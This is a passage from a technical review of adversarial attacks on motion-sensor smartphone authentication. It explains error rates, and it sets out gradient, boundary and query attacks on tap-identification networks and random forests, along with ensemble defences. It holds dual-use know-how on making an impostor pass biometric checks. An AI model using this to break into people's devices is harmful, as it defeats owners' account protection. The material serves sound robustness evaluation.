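# Adversarial perturbations against motion-based user verification, and the defences tested

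## How motion signals verify a user, and how errors are counted

Continuous verification repeatedly checks, during use, that the person using a device is still its owner. A PIN or fingerprint is checked only at unlocking, so a thief who grabs the phone a minute later can use the open session. Phones and watches already carry motion sensors that could be used for continuous verification. The accelerometer measures acceleration and the gyroscope measures rotation, each on three axes. People differ in how they walk and in how a phone tilts under their thumb, and these differences can serve as a behavioural biometric, a pattern of behaviour that helps a device recognise a person. *Sensor-based Continuous Authentication of Smartphones' Users Using Behavioral Biometrics* (Abuhamad, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2020) surveyed more than 140 approaches to continuous authentication, of which 28 relied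 on motion and another 19 on gait.

Motion-based verifiers use trained classifiers, which are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are small changes to an input, computed to make a classifier decide wrongly. In motion signals, they could let a stranger pass as the owner or lock the owner out. Researchers have tried both attacks, mostly between 2018 and 2024, but reported their results in units that cannot be converted into one another. Comparing the results requires knowing what a verifier does with a stretch of sensor data and which mistakes each error rate counts.

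### From sensor readings to a decision

An app can only suggest a sensor reading rate to the operating system. Sprager and Juric (2015) note in their review of gait systems, *Inertial Sensor-Based Gait Recognition*, that the intervals between readings vary in practice. Most designs therefore first interpolate the readings onto an even time grid. A few tens of readings per second are enough for natural walking. For hand movements on a phone, *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) gives a figure of around 50 per second.

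Software then cuts the stream into short stretches called windows, and the classifier makes one decision per window. Windows often last 1 to 10 seconds. A five-second window at 50 readings per second, with three accelerometer and three gyroscope channels, holds 1,500 numbers that an attacker can change. Some designs place windows around events instead of at regular intervals. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (Hyakuda and Jing, 2026) describes a glove that records finger pressure and hand motion during typing, with a 600-millisecond window around every key press.

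What the classifier receives may be the window itself or a list of features computed from it. The best-documented example of the feature route is HMOG, a set of measurements of hand movement, orientation and grasp. Sitová, Šeděnka and colleagues (2015), in *HMOG*, recorded 100 people typing on one model of phone, sitting and walking, with the sensors running at 100 readings per second. For each tap they computed 96 features, such as the change in a sensor's average between the 100 milliseconds before the tap and the 100 milliseconds after it, or the time the phone took to settle again. Hyakuda and Jing took the other route. They resampled each window to 45 time steps, rescaled every channel to zero mean and unit variance within the window, and passed the result to a neural network. (They did add ten computed channels for pressure level, because the rescaling had erased how firmly each finger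 pressed.)

A network that takes raw readings is differentiable with respect to the signal, so an attacker who has the network can compute directly which readings to adjust. If the system uses hand-made features, the attacker must also find a signal that produces the desired feature values.

Before any of this works, the owner has to enrol by supplying samples. Abuhamad and colleagues distinguish systems that store a template and measure similarity to it from systems that train a model and read off a probability. Sitová and colleagues used templates: the average of the owner's training vectors, compared with a new vector by summing the differences feature by feature, each divided by the owner's own standard deviation on that feature. Their verifiers learned from the owner's data alone, because training on other people would have meant passing biometric data between phone users. Either way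 the output is a score $s(x)$ for the window $x$, and the decision rule is the same:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } s(x) \ge t, \text{ otherwise refuse.}$$

Here $t$ is the threshold, a number that the designer sets. (Where the classifier yields a distance instead of a similarity, the inequality turns round.)

Verification systems rarely judge a session from a single window. Sitová and colleagues averaged the feature vectors over 20 to 140 seconds before scoring them. Hyakuda and Jing scored each keystroke and then averaged the last few scores. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), which used pulse data from a wristband, replaced each decision with the majority of the recent decisions before it, and this removed most of the brief false refusals. Another common rule, described in *Continuous Authentication Using One-class Classifiers and their Fusion* (2017), locks the device after a certain number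 of refusals in a row.

### Identification is a different task

Everything so far concerns verification, which means deciding whether a window came from one claimed user or from someone else. On a phone the claim is implicit, since whoever holds the device is in effect claiming to be its owner. Identification means choosing which enrolled user produced a window, with no claim to check. Sprager and Juric treat the two as separate functions of a gait system, and training a network for one does not automatically provide error rates for the other. The distinction matters for the attack literature because *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification* (2020) is about identification from phone motion data.

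The natural measure for identification is the misclassification rate, the share of windows assigned to the wrong class. It is tempting to read a high one as the chance that an intruder gets in. Take an invented case with 50 enrolled users, where perturbations push the misclassification rate to 90%. One of the 50 wants to enter one particular colleague's account. Nine in ten of her windows now go to somebody else, but there are 49 somebody elses, and on average each of them receives

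$$\frac{0.90}{49} \approx 1.8\%$$

of her windows. That average holds however unevenly the errors fall. The account she wants might receive almost all of them, if the two people move alike, or none at all. The misclassification rate cannot tell these cases apart.

If a system used these decisions to guard an account, the same 90% would mean that it refused the legitimate user nine times in ten, because the network fails to recognise her in every window it assigns to another person. Testing a perturbation designed only to cause some wrong answer therefore gives good evidence about locking people out but weak evidence about breaking in. To show a break-in among 50 users, an experimenter has to choose the victim's account beforehand and count the windows that the network assigns to it.

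### Two error rates and one threshold

Verification has two error rates, each with its own denominator. *GANTouch* (2022), a study of touchscreen verification, defines them in the standard way:

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{impostor attempts accepted}}{\text{all impostor attempts}}, \qquad \text{FRR} = \frac{\text{genuine attempts refused}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}.$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate (FAR) and raises the false rejection rate (FRR). The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Most studies report the EER because it summarises this trade-off in one number.

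The figures in the table below are invented. They cover 200 windows from an owner and 1,000 from impostors, each scored between 0 and 1. The last column shows results for the same impostor windows after an attacker has perturbed them.

| Threshold | Owner refused (FRR) | Impostors accepted (FAR) | Perturbed impostors accepted (FAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |
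| 0.5 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| 0.7 | 36 of 200 (18%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) |
| 0.8 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

Suppose a phone's verifier has an equal error rate (EER) of 5% without an attack, at a threshold of 0.5, and the phone ships with that threshold. If the phone then accepts 60% of an attacker's perturbed windows, 60% is the attack's actual success rate. An EER recalculated on the attacked data would be only 30%, because the false acceptance and false rejection rates now meet at a threshold of 0.8. This understates the attack's success by assuming that the defender could raise the threshold after seeing the attack. It also obscures the fact that, at 0.8, the phone would refuse its owner on 30% of windows instead of 5%.

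Evaluators must fix the threshold on clean data before the attack, then report both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate (FRR) at that threshold. A defender may choose a strict threshold, but the clean results must then include the higher FRR, because the system will wrongly reject the owner more often in everyday use, whether or not anyone attacks.

Averaging the two rates can similarly obscure an attack's effect. *GANTouch* also reports the half total error rate, (FAR + FRR)/2, which in the invented example would be 32.5% at the shipped threshold, well below the 60% FAR. The study gives FAR and FRR separately as well, and notes that FRR stays the same in its attack scenarios. An intruder who alters her own input doesn't affect the owner's attempts. For an attack that tries to lock the owner out, FRR is the rate to watch.

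The clean baseline may also be unreliable, and if its error rate is too low, an attack's effect will look larger than it is. Eberz (2018), in the thesis *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, tested one accelerometer-based gait method on two sets of recordings. With 14 people and a phone strapped to the lower leg, the EER was 8.44%. With 24 people holding the phone in the hand and walking at several speeds, it was 28.4%, perhaps because the training half of the data contained mostly slow walking. Many studies also draw their training windows at random from the whole recording, so the classifier trains on data recorded later than some of the data it is tested on, or they include the eventual impostor among the training examples. *Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (2017), the conference paper behind that part of the thesis,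 puts the resulting underestimate of the error rates at 81% for random sampling and 63% for including the impostor.

### What counts as a perturbation

Let $x$ be a window, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

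$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible while keeping the perturbation size, measured by some norm, under the cap $\varepsilon$. Some attacks instead search for the smallest $\delta$ that changes the decision.

A value of $\varepsilon$ means little without its norm. Under the maximum norm, $L_\infty$, no single reading may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The Euclidean norm, $L_2$, limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so it permits a large change in a few readings if the rest don't change. If each of the 1,500 numbers in the five-second window shifts by 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.1 under the first norm and about 3.9 under the second. Acceleration and rotation have different units, so a single cap over both makes sense only after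 some rescaling, and the rescaling determines how large a physical movement the cap allows. Under the per-window rescaling that Hyakuda and Jing used, adding a constant to an accelerometer channel has no effect on the rescaled channel, because subtracting the mean removes it.

The formula covers two aims. An attacker who wants to be accepted as the owner starts with an impostor's window and needs $s(x+\delta) \ge t$, while one who wants to lock the owner out starts with the owner's window and needs $s(x+\delta) < t$. In a two-class verifier, both amount to raising the loss on the correct label, but success is counted in FAR for the first and in FRR for the second. In an identification network, locking a user out still requires only some wrong answer, but entering a chosen account $y^*$ means *minimising* the loss $L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y^*)$, which is usually harder within the same cap.

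An intruder has the phone in her hand, whereas a saboteur has to interfere with the signal while the owner is using the phone.

### What the attacker knows

Ordinary FAR figures come from comparing the owner's template with recordings of other participants who are not trying to deceive the system, known as zero-effort impostors. Computing a perturbation requires more from an attacker, and how much more varies a lot between experiments.

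In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters, and can therefore calculate how the loss responds to each reading in the window. This is the most favourable position for an attacker, so it gives a sense of how fragile the model is at worst, but a thief is unlikely to know this much. A black-box attacker either sees only the model's outputs, which may be a score or just "accept" or "refuse", or has no access to the model and only has similar data. An attacker who sees the outputs can try many variants of a window and keep the ones that help. An attacker who has only similar data can train a substitute model, compute a perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation also works against the real model, which is called transfer.

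Trying many variants on a phone is slow. Abuhamad and colleagues observe that a verifier must collect, process and classify a window before each decision, which limits how often it can decide. At five seconds per window, 10,000 trials on the device itself would take almost 14 hours, and a lock-out rule would normally end the session long before that. Black-box experiments that use thousands of queries therefore tend to rely on an extra assumption, such as access to a copy of the system that accepts recorded files at full speed.

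An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. This knowledge is separate from access to the model, since a black-box attacker can also know that a phone filters its signals or combines windows. If a designer adds a smoothing filter in front of the classifier, an adaptive white-box attacker includes the filter in the calculation and looks for a perturbation that survives it. Testing the filter only against perturbations computed before it was added therefore gives little evidence of how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

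### Why combining windows may not help

Since a session decision draws on several windows, a natural reply to all of this is that an attacker would have to win again and again. For ordinary errors the reply is a good one. Take the invented phone at its shipped threshold, where a single impostor window passes with probability 0.05, and let five windows vote. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five pass is

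$$\binom{5}{3}0.05^3\,0.95^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.05^4\,0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.12\%.$$

Five votes have cut the false acceptance rate by a factor of more than forty. At the attacked rate of 0.60, the same formula gives about 68%, so the attacker does better against the vote than against a single window. This happens because majority voting pushes probabilities away from one half. The formula also assumes that the windows are independent. If the same weakness in the model lets through either all five perturbed windows or none, the figure stays at 60%.

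A rule that locks the phone after three refusals in a row behaves somewhat differently, because a single streak ends the session. With independent five-second windows, an ordinary impostor would last about 17 seconds on average before the lock, and the owner would go nearly 12 hours between false alarms. The attacker with a 60% success rate per window would last about two minutes, and one with a 90% rate would last an hour and a half. These rates are invented, but the calculations suggest that raising an attack's per-window success rate from 60% to 90% greatly extends the time before the phone locks.

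In practice, errors are correlated even when nobody is attacking. Eberz explains that a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 10% could mean that the system catches every impostor nine times out of ten, and so soon catches them all, or that it never catches one impostor in ten. His accelerometer gait data was closer to the second case. A few pairs of people accounted for many of the false acceptances, and checking more windows does little to help the system tell such a pair apart.

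Published gains from combining data are similarly mixed. In *An HMM-based Multi-sensor Approach for Continuous Mobile Authentication* (2017), which used touch, accelerometer and gyroscope data, the EER fell from 11.25% after one gesture to 0% after 17. In Hyakuda and Jing's glove data, from ten participants including one genuine user, it fell from 0.53% after three keystrokes to 0.18% after five, though the result depended strongly on which impostor they tested. Sitová and colleagues tested many more people and found a slower improvement. Combining motion, tap and typing features from seated users, they reached an EER of 15.25% with 20 seconds of data and, at best, 10.05% with up to 140 seconds. A majority vote of seven independent 20-second decisions, each wrong 15.25% of the time, would have reduced the error to about 1.3%.

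Errors across windows are already correlated, and an attacker who perturbs every window adds another common cause. The attacker applies the same method to the same model each time, so whatever made the attack succeed on the first window is likely to be present for the next. Finding out how likely requires attacking whole sessions under the system's actual rule for combining window results, because a success rate on separate windows, however high, does not measure this dependence.

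## Gradient and boundary attacks on networks that recognise users by their taps

Benegui and Ionescu (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for User Identification based on Motion Sensors*, showed that a neural network could usually identify which of 50 people was using a phone from its motion during a single tap on the screen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification* (2020), they attacked networks of this kind. They took four attacks that other researchers had developed for photographs and applied them to the tap data. The attacks caused networks that normally misidentified fewer than one tap in ten to misidentify almost all of them. The error rate alone doesn't show how large the changes were or which users the networks named instead, and the consequences for a phone depend on both.

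### Turning a tap into a picture

The taps come from the HMOG recordings. Sitová and colleagues expected taps to be distinctive because tapping combines a grip that steadies the phone with one that aims a finger at a small target, and people divide the work between the two differently. Benegui and Ionescu used the first 200 taps each person made while seated. Each tap's window runs from half a second before the finger lands to one second after. At about 100 readings per second, that gives roughly 150 values on each of the six sensor axes. Linear interpolation then stretches or shrinks each signal to exactly 150 values, giving 900 per tap.

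The next step turns these signals into a grey-scale picture, so that a convolutional network, a type designed for images, can process them. For each signal, the software subtracts the lowest value, divides by the signal's Euclidean norm and rescales the result to grey levels between 0 and 255. Each signal then forms one row of pixels. The network's first layer combines pixels in three-by-three patches, so in a picture with only six rows it could never combine the first signal directly with the fifth. Benegui and Ionescu therefore repeated the signals in an order that brings every group of three into neighbouring rows at least once. A simple algorithm built this order by repeatedly adding the fewest rows needed to include a missing group.

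The finished picture has 25 rows of 150 pixels, or 3,750 pixels, but only 900 independent numbers. One signal fills five rows and each of the others fills four.

The 2020 study used 200 taps from each of 50 users and convolutional networks with 4, 6, 9 and 12 layers. In the 2019 designs, the 6-layer network had three convolutional layers, two layers of 256 units each and an output layer with one unit per user. The 9- and 12-layer versions repeated the convolutional layers. Without an attack, the four 2020 networks misidentified between 4.45% and 8.25% of taps, compared with 10.25% for the best 2019 network. Random guessing among 50 users would be wrong 98% of the time.

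These clean error rates may be too low. People often tap more than once every 1.5 seconds while typing, so neighbouring windows can share readings. Unless the split between training and test data keeps overlapping windows together, the network is tested partly on motion it was trained on. Sitting also makes the task more uniform than it is in daily use. Siirtola, Komulainen and Kellokumpu (2019), in *Effect of context in swipe gesture-based continuous authentication on smartphones*, used swipes from the same recordings and needed separate models for different activities, such as sitting and walking, to keep verification errors low.

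### How 900 small changes become a large one

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest of the four attacks. It is easiest to follow on a verifier that just multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{900} w_i x_i + b, \qquad \text{accept if } s(x) \ge 0.$$

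Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 1 and each weight is +0.02 or −0.02. If the readings were independent, the score would have a standard deviation across windows of $0.02 \times \sqrt{900} = 0.6$. An impostor's tap scores −1.2, two standard deviations below the threshold.

The attacker now raises every reading that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and lowers every reading that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.002 to the score, but they all push in the same direction:

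$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{900} |w_i| = 0.1 \times 900 \times 0.02 = 1.8.$$

The score rises to 0.6 and the verifier accepts the impostor, though no reading has moved by more than a tenth of its usual variation. If the attacker had chosen the 900 directions at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.06. Knowing the weights makes changes of the same size thirty times as effective. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a picture of 3,750 pixels with equally sized weights it would be about 61.

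A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, so FGSM uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on the loss. The attack takes one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

In an identification network, $y$ is the person who made the tap, and the step makes the network less likely to identify that person. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. One kind of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed test set, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

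They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear scorer above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts part of that explanation. In its experiments, an original image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. FGSM still works, but we can't use the arithmetic for the linear scorer to predict what value of $\varepsilon$ a 12-layer network would withstand.

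### Three other ways to find a perturbation

FGSM moves every input by the same amount, which often changes more than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead looked for the smallest change, measured by the $L_2$ norm, that alters the decision. For the linear scorer, the shortest route to the threshold has an exact formula:

$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

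In the invented example, DeepFool's shortest step moves each reading by 0.067 instead of 0.1 and brings the score from −1.2 to exactly 0. DeepFool then lengthens the change by 2% so that it crosses the threshold. For a neural network, it calculates the shortest step as if the network were linear around the current input, takes that step, and repeats until the answer changes.

With 50 users, 49 decision boundaries separate the correct user from the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary and moves the input towards the nearest, so the attacker doesn't choose which user the input is mistaken for. On image networks, FGSM's changes were about 3.5 to 25 times larger than DeepFool's, even though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which FGSM fooled the network on 90% of the images.

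The Jacobian saliency map attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), makes larger changes to selected inputs. The attacker picks a target user $k$ and calculates how each pixel $x_i$ affects the network's output $F_j$ for every user $j$. Each pixel then receives a score:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq k} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq k} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

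The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the first line discards any pixel that would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of everyone else. The attack changes the pixels with the highest scores, recalculates, and repeats until the network names the target. It is therefore suitable for testing whether an intruder can enter a particular account, but the 2020 study counted an attack as successful if the network named any wrong user.

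FGSM, DeepFool and the saliency map attack are white-box attacks because they require the network's gradients. The Boundary Attack needs only the network's final decision. It starts with an input that the network already misclassifies, such as the original picture with a lot of random noise added. In each iteration it takes a random step that keeps the distance from the original the same, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new picture if the network still misclassifies it. Over thousands of iterations, the picture moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original.

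### Near-total error, without a measure of size

On the network under attack, the 2020 study found misclassification rates between 99.5% and 100%. The rates come with no norm or cap $\varepsilon$, so they don't show how much the pictures had to change. The researchers generated the attacks with Foolbox, a software library, without stating which version. Two pages of its documentation, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* and Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, list these default settings, which may differ from the ones in the study:

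| Attack | Access needed | Default limits |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | Tries 1,000 step sizes between 0 and 1 until the answer is wrong |
| DeepFool | Gradients | Up to 100 steps, considering the 10 likeliest classes |
| Saliency map | Gradients | Changes a pixel by a tenth of the input range, up to 7 times |
| Boundary | Final answer only | Up to 5,000 iterations, with initial steps of 0.01 |

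With the default version of FGSM, a rate near 100% is less surprising than it sounds. The software keeps increasing $\varepsilon$ for each picture until the network makes a mistake. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest permitted step is enough to turn a black pixel white. One network might fail at a barely measurable change and another only after the picture has become unrecognisable, and both would appear in a table as 100%. (Even unlimited steps don't guarantee success, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found data on which FGSM missed some images however large they made $\varepsilon$.)

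The Boundary Attack raises a sharper problem, because the 2020 study stopped it after 5 iterations. In a second attack library, ARES, each step towards the original covers a set fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 1% and all five steps succeed, the remaining distance is

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95$$

of what it was at the start. Foolbox can also enlarge a step by a factor of 1.5 when the search is going well. If it did so after every iteration, which is generous, about 87% of the initial distance would still remain. At a steady 1%, it takes 69 successful steps just to halve the distance.

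By default, Foolbox finds the attack's starting point by mixing in more and more random noise until the network gives a wrong answer. Any search that finds such a point has already succeeded, and the iterations that follow only make the change smaller. With a limit of five iterations, the perturbations are probably almost as large as the starting noise. The experiment therefore mainly shows that enough random noise makes the networks give wrong answers, and it provides little evidence about their resistance to small computed changes.

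Researchers often judge the size of a perturbation to a photograph by eye. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes how a larger $\varepsilon$ in FGSM causes more errors but makes the change easier for people to detect. Nobody watches a phone's accelerometer readings, so this test doesn't carry over to motion data. It would be better to compare the perturbation with the natural variation between two taps by the same person. A filter that looks for unusual signals will have trouble finding perturbations smaller than that variation, but may easily catch ones several times larger.

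### Why some perturbations work on other networks

The 2020 study also tested whether perturbations computed on one of the four networks worked on the others. DeepFool examples barely transferred, but saliency-map examples computed on the 12-layer network raised the other networks' error rates to between 83.6% and 93.2%.

DeepFool does poorly because it is designed to move a tap only just past the threshold. In the linear example, its perturbed tap scores only 0.024. Suppose a second verifier has the same weights, except that 45 of the 900 have the opposite sign, and also gives the original tap a score of −1.2. The DeepFool change now adds about 1.10 instead of 1.22, leaving the score at −0.10, and the second verifier rejects the tap. The FGSM change with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ loses the same proportion of its effect but still adds 1.62, which raises the score to 0.42, so the second verifier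 accepts the tap.

DeepFool is useful for measuring how close a network is to making a mistake, but it works poorly for attacking a network the attacker has never seen. An attacker could make its changes transfer better by extending them well beyond the decision boundary, though this would make them larger.

Perturbation size may also explain the success of the saliency-map examples. With Foolbox's defaults, the attack can shift a pixel by up to 70% of the input range, so its examples can fool the networks even if they differ more from one another. The attack may also have picked out features that all the networks depend on. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare the attacks at equal perturbation size, for instance by scaling DeepFool's changes up to the $L_2$ norm of the saliency-map changes.

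The four networks were also similar, since they learned to recognise the same 50 people from the same kind of picture and their architectures differed mainly in depth. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same underlying linear classifier, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the others. They tested this on handwritten digits by computing adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. The first, a linear model, chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 84.6% of the cases where both made a mistake. The second, which classifies by closeness to learned centres, did so in 54.3% of such cases. Transfer from a convolutional network to a verifier built on hand-made features could therefore be weaker than transfer between the four networks here.

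### A vote in which one member is compromised

Combining the four networks is one possible defence, and the 2020 study tested a weighted vote among them. On clean taps, the vote had an error rate of 2.45%, a little over half that of the best single network. Under the strongest attack, its error rate rose to 86.75%.

The attacker had computed the perturbations on one of the voting networks, so that network was wrong almost every time. One wrong vote does little damage when the other three networks are right and have similar weights, so the vote should cope well with DeepFool. With saliency-map examples, the other three are usually wrong too. If they err at the rates given above (83.6% for the lowest, 93.2% for the highest and the third somewhere between) and their mistakes are independent, all three would be wrong together on between 65% and 73% of taps. If the vote fails more often than this,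 either the networks tend to fail on the same taps or the vote also loses some taps that one network identifies correctly. Both are likely, the second because one correct network can't outvote two others of similar weight that agree on the same wrong user.

Goodfellow and colleagues had reported much the same for images in 2014. They trained twelve networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, and combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble's error rate was 87.9% on FGSM examples computed against a single member and 91.1% on examples computed against all twelve together.

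The 2020 vote among four networks was tested only against perturbations computed on one of them. An adaptive attacker who knew all four could add up their weighted losses and follow the gradient of the sum, which would probably push the error rate above 86.75%. For an attacker who knows none of the four, 86.75% may be too high, because the perturbations were computed on a network that votes. A fairer test would compute them on a fifth network, trained on different people, that has no vote.

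### Pixels that no movement could produce

The attacks changed the pictures made from a phone's sensor signals, not the signals themselves. Each picture contains four or five copies of every signal, and in a picture made from a real tap the copies are identical. An attack that treats all 3,750 pixels as independent can raise a reading in one row and lower the same reading in another, which no movement of the phone could produce.

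Another linear scorer can be used to estimate how much this freedom helps. Suppose it gives four copies of one reading weights of equal size but random sign. An attacker who can change each copy separately gets the full effect of four weights. If all four copies have to move together, some of the weights cancel, leaving the effect of 1.5 weights on average. With five copies, the effects are those of 5 and 1.875 weights. In both cases, the pixel attack appears about 2.7 times stronger than an attack on the signal itself. If the weights on the copies all have the same sign, the two attacks are equally strong.

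A defender could detect the mismatch by checking whether the copies agree, or remove it by averaging them before classification. Neither defence would help for long, because the conversion from signal to picture is simple arithmetic. A white-box attacker can trace the gradient back through it, add up the contributions from the copies and change the 900 readings instead of the picture. Redrawing the picture from the changed readings would then produce matching rows. That attack might succeed nearly as often, but the 2020 error rates aren't enough to establish this.

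Rescaling also hides the physical size of a change. For example, acceleration during one tap might vary over a range of 0.2 m/s² along one axis and 4 m/s² along another. If the conversion stretches both signals over the full grey scale, a change of ten grey levels corresponds to about 0.008 m/s² on the first axis and 0.16 m/s² on the second. A uniform cap on pixel changes therefore allows twenty times as much physical change on the second axis.

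Researchers still represent motion data as images. *Wearables-based user identity recognition through image representation of motion sensor data sequences* (2025), a Bilkent University thesis, combines these images with vision models pretrained on other images. Robustness tests for such systems, too, should perturb the sensor readings before they are converted to images and report the size of the perturbation in physical units.

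### From a wrong name to an open account

The four networks perform closed-set identification: they must assign every tap to one of the 50 enrolled users, even if someone else made it. A thief is normally not enrolled, but the 2020 experiment started only from taps by enrolled users. Its error rates are not false acceptance rates, because they count every wrong identification equally.

A network's wrong answers can be spread very unevenly across classes. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on ten kinds of small photograph. Of the inputs it labelled confidently, it called 49.7% frogs and none airplanes. When they used one gradient step to push noise towards a chosen class, they succeeded every time for frogs but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They also warned that targeting one class may get harder as the number of classes grows. Tap networks may be just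 as uneven, which would matter particularly for the Boundary Attack results, because that attack started from noise.

A test on verification would have been feasible, because Benegui and Ionescu had already built a verifier in their 2019 paper. They removed the output layer of their 6-layer network and used the 256 numbers from the layer before it as input to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. They trained one for each owner on 20 of the owner's taps and 100 taps from other people, then tested it with taps from people whose data had not been used to train the support vector machine. The false acceptance rate was 3.10% and the false rejection rate 3.45% per tap, with the threshold set to keep the two rates within one percentage point of each other.

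The best version of this verifier computes a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, so its score is

$$s(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b,$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the network's 256 numbers. Every part of this is differentiable with respect to the picture. An attacker could start from a stranger's tap, follow the gradient of $s$ until it crosses the fixed threshold, and count acceptances at several perturbation sizes. This would turn the 3.10% into an attacked FAR for one chosen owner. The tap networks' near-total misidentification suggests that the attacked FAR would be high, but the support vector machine uses the 256 numbers differently from the original output layer, so the rates need not match.

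Clean accuracy has improved since then. *Relative Attention-based One-Class Adversarial Autoencoder for Continuous Authentication of Smartphone Users* (2022) reports an EER of 1.05% on HMOG data, with a FAR of 0.77% and an FRR of 1.39%. "Adversarial" in the title refers to training networks against each other, and the reported rates are for unperturbed motion data. A lower clean error doesn't imply that an attacker must change an impostor's tap more to get it past the threshold. In the 2020 study, the vote of four networks had the lowest clean error of the classifiers tested but failed on 86.75% of the perturbed taps.

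## A query attack on random forests trained on daily activities

Three of the four attacks on the tap networks followed the network's gradient. That doesn't work on a random forest, another common type of classifier, because its output stays constant over small changes in the input and then jumps. In *Data-driven behavioural biometrics for continuous and adaptive user verification*, Verma, Moghaddam and Anwar (2021) tested a random-forest system with an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. The attack cut the accuracy of motion-based identification from 97.6% to 28%. They don't report how large the changes were or how many queries the attack needed. The software they used can also behave very differently on a forest depending on one setting.

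### Recognising people while they walk, type and eat

The recordings come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *WISDM Smartphone and Smartwatch Activity and Biometrics Dataset* (2019). In it, 51 people perform 18 activities for three minutes each, while a phone and a smartwatch record acceleration and rotation 20 times a second. The activities include walking, jogging, typing, clapping, brushing teeth and eating pasta. Verma and colleagues used a transformed version of the dataset, which describes each 10-second window from one sensor by a list of computed features instead of its 600 readings.

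A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree puts a window through a series of tests, such as whether a feature is above 0.4, until the window reaches an end point with a probability for each user. The forest's confidence score for a user is the average of that user's probabilities across the trees.

Verma and colleagues trained one identification forest per activity, with the 51 people as its classes. For verification, which they call authentication, they trained a separate forest for each combination of user and activity, 918 in all. On a real phone, other software would first have to recognise the activity to choose the right forest. They also tried support vector machines, neural networks and XGBoost, another tree-based method. The random forest had the best average accuracy, and a lack of data hurt the neural networks' performance.

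| Activity | Phone accelerometer | Phone and watch accelerometers | All four sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 97.6% | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| Climbing stairs | 92.3% | 78.6% | 67.9% |
| Typing | 97.8% | 93.3% | 78.4% |
| Clapping | 98.8% | 94.7% | 84.1% |
| Drinking | 98.8% | 84.9% | 68.2% |
| Eating a sandwich | 96.4% | 83.3% | 65.2% |
| Average of all 18 | 95.7% | 86.3% | 72.6% |

These are the forests' identification accuracies without an attack. Oddly, accuracy falls as sensors are added. One test set had 457 windows with the phone's accelerometer and 1,033 with all four sensors, so the windows from each sensor probably went in as separate examples. If so, the forest would never have received the four signals from the same moment together, which could explain the drop.

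The clean accuracies may overstate how accurate the system would be in everyday use. Three minutes of recording per person and activity give only 18 separate windows, and the ten-fold cross-validation used for identification splits these between training and testing. The forest is therefore tested on windows recorded within a minute or two of those it was trained on. For verification, Verma and colleagues at least kept the impostors in the test data out of the training data, which avoids one of the errors that Eberz measured.

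### Measuring a slope with two queries

The attack is called zeroth-order optimisation, or ZOO, because it uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed it for image networks. An attacker submits an input, called a query, and reads off the confidence score $F_j(x)$ for every class $j$. To cause any wrong answer, the attack looks for an input $x$ that minimises

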